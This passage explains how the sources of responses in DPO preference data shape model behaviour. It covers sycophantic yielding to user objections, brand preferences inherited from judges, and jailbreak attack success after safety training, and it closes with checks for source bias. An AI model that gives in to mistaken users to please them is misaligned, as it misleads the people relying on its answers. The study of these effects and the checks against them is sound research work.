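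The effect also occurs outside Olmo 3. The published Tülu 3 model, trained on judged responses from many models, gave in less often after DPO (7%) than before it (11%). When Blank and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts but replaced the responses with ones from the two Qwen models, the rate rose to 27%. Six other preference-training methods produced rates at least as high as DPO's. Training a model to imitate the chosen responses in the full Olmo 3 dataset, without the rejected ones, raised the rate only to 21%.

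However, the way the user objects makes a big difference. In a further test, when the user named a specific wrong answer, as in "No, the answer is B", Qwen3-0.6B gave in 59% of the time and Qwen3-32B 54%, so the smaller model was no longer the firmer one. Olmo 3 gave in 97% of the time both before and after DPO. DPO changed only how the model reacted to objections that offered no alternative.

The study doesn't explain how ordinary answers carry this trait. Perhaps the small Qwen model tends to stick to its earlier answer because it is little affected by what the user says next. If so, training another model to be less like the Qwen model would make it more responsive to users, including mistaken ones. This explanation would fit the difference between the two kinds of objection, but nobody has tested it.

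### Why removing bad examples did not help

The problem does not seem to come from a few bad pairs. To look for suspicious pairs, Blank and colleagues compared the change inside the model after DPO with the difference between the two responses in each pair. Dropping the 30,000 most suspicious pairs had eliminated 63% of another unwanted behaviour in earlier work, but here dropping 60,000 barely changed the rate.

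A second method scored each pair by how much it favoured responses that a model would give if told to yield to social pressure. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs raised the rate by less than 3 percentage points compared with training on 25,000 random pairs. With Olmo 3's own training settings, the choice of pairs made no difference.

The amount of data mattered more. With random samples of the Qwen pairs, the rate was 14% for 10,000 pairs, 27% for 50,000 and 31% for 75,000. The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset, which would also explain why filtering fails. After 60,000 pairs are removed, the remaining pairs are still far more than enough to produce the full effect.

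*How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) describes a similar case with brands. In the 260,000 Olmo 3 pairs, the brands that models pick appear three times in chosen responses and once in rejected ones, yet DPO shifted the model towards other models' favourites. For Tülu 3, the study looked at cases where the judge, GPT-4o, recommended a different brand from the base model's favourite. In these cases, DPO moved Tülu's choices 8 percentage points towards GPT-4o's brand (90% interval 2 to 14). That interval is wide, and the pairs may contain indirect associations that a search for brand names would miss.

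### When the trained model's own answers always lose

Preference pairs are particularly risky when every chosen response comes from other models and every rejected one comes from the model in training. This setup is tempting because it seems to pair the model's own mistakes with better responses.

*AIR* compared three ways of pairing a response from Tülu-3-8B-SFT with one from another model. In the first, the judge's scores determined which response was chosen. In the other two, it was fixed in advance whether Tülu-3-8B-SFT supplied the chosen or the rejected response, but the chosen response still had a high score and the rejected one a low score.

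| Pairs | Arena-Hard | WildBench | LiveBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 13.8 | 12.5 | 24.3 | 16.9 |
| Either side can win | 34.7 | 28.0 | 25.5 | 29.4 |
| Own responses always chosen | 27.6 | 22.0 | 20.5 | 23.4 |
| Own responses always rejected | 15.9 | 12.4 | 19.3 | 15.9 |

The last result is closer to a complete loss of the benefit from training than to the "catastrophic alignment collapse" that He and colleagues call it. There was a real drop below the untrained model only on LiveBench. The failure is still striking, because all three datasets used the same mix of models to write the responses and differed only in which models' responses were chosen and which were rejected.

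Suppose a turn of phrase appears in 90% of Tülu's responses and 10% of the others'. If Tülu's responses are always rejected, the phrase predicts the label 90% of the time, but if they are rejected only half the time, it predicts the label no better than chance. When they are always rejected, training also makes the model's usual way of writing less likely, including its good habits. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues saw something similar when fresh GPT-4-turbo answers were always preferred to Llama's own and the model got worse.

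Allowing either the model's own responses or other models' responses to be chosen scored 2.6 points higher than using only the model's own and 1.4 points higher than using only other models'. Developers who want to avoid the problem altogether can follow the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* and have the model being trained write both responses, though the responses will be somewhat less varied.

### Mixed sources in safety training

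Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested the same arrangement in safety training. They trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 10,000 safety prompts, with the responses coming from different sources. They then tried 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate the replies from 1 to 5, counting a 5 as a successful attack. A second measure counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no standard refusal phrase. These are the averages over the six models:

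| Chosen and rejected responses | Successful attacks, GPT-4o's rating | Successful attacks, no refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset's preferred response over the model's own | 57% | 86% |
| Larger models' over the model's own | 55% | 85% |
| GPT-4o's over the model's own | 54% | 77% |
| Best and worst from 6 models of similar size | 28% | 63% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 26% | 74% |
| Best and worst from 11 models | 22% | 36% |
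| Best and worst of the model's own | 14% | 54% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety best from their own responses. The first three methods do worst on both measures, which is strong evidence against them. But they also differ from the last method in how responses are labeled. They reject the model's own answer without checking it, even if it is a good refusal, whereas the last method uses a reward model to pick the best and worst of the model's own answers. Wrong labels could therefore account for much of the difference in results.

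The comparison with 11 models is fairer, because a reward model chose the responses there too. The model's own responses do 8 percentage points better on GPT-4o's rating but 18 points worse on refusal phrases. A reply can be harmless without containing a stock refusal, so GPT-4o's rating is probably the better measure. Even so, the case for using only a model's own responses is much weaker than the case against always rejecting them.

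The pairs of GPT-4o's answers with the model's own show clear signs of a shortcut. The training loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps, and a linear classifier could tell chosen from rejected responses almost perfectly. But the researchers' attempts to remove the shortcut from the pairs in the first row all failed. For one model, the attack success rate was 51% originally, 49% after matching average lengths, 60% after removing stray formatting, and 53% after keeping only pairs whose responses were equally relevant. Either the shortcut was subtler or wrong labels were keeping the attack success rate high.

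Ordinary benchmarks might not have revealed any of this. In a parallel experiment with general prompts, the choice of source changed the average score on five standard tests by at most about 2 points for any of the six models.

### Checking a dataset for source bias

Some biases only show up across thousands of pairs, so reading individual pairs won't reveal them. These studies suggest three checks on the dataset as a whole.

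The easiest check is to train a classifier to pick the chosen response in each pair using only style features, such as length, headings, lists and bold text. It should be tested on prompts it hasn't seen, and separately for each topic, since opposite habits in different topics can cancel out in the total. Accuracy well above 50% is a reason to look closer, although some features, such as length, may go with quality for good reasons. Accuracy near 50% is only partly reassuring. The failed repairs in *More is Less* suggest that a list of obvious features can miss what matters, so a second classifier that reads the full text is useful. It also helps to count how often each generator's responses are chosen. If one generator's are always chosen and another's are always rejected, it is better to have both supply chosen and rejected responses than to remove features one by one.

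Reversed-label training shows whether a change in behaviour comes from the contrast between the two responses. The developer trains one copy of the model on the normal labels and another on swapped ones. With the Qwen pairs, one copy gave in to users 38% of the time and the other 0.6%, so the contrast was clearly responsible. If both copies change in the same direction, something else about the training is probably the cause. For example, Lee and colleagues' models improved at mathematics even when wrong answers were chosen over right ones. The test needs enough data, because a trial with 10,000 of the Qwen pairs would have moved the rate by only about 2 percentage points, which is easy to miss. The reversed copy is useful only for comparison, because it also learns to prefer worse answers. Blank and colleagues' reversed copy fell from 56% to 39% on a broad knowledge test, partly because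 many of its answers ran past the length limit.

Behavioural tests before and after training are the most direct check, and they should cover traits that the data was never meant to change. Developers can also run them on the generators before building any pairs, which would have revealed the 23-fold difference between the two Qwen models without any training. The tests should vary the user's wording, because models reacted so differently when the user named an alternative. For the missed-dose question, a tester could let the model advise against taking two tablets and then reply "That's wrong", "My doctor said two is fine" or just "Are you sure?" Like training pairs about agreement, the tests also need cases in which the user rightly corrects a wrong answer.
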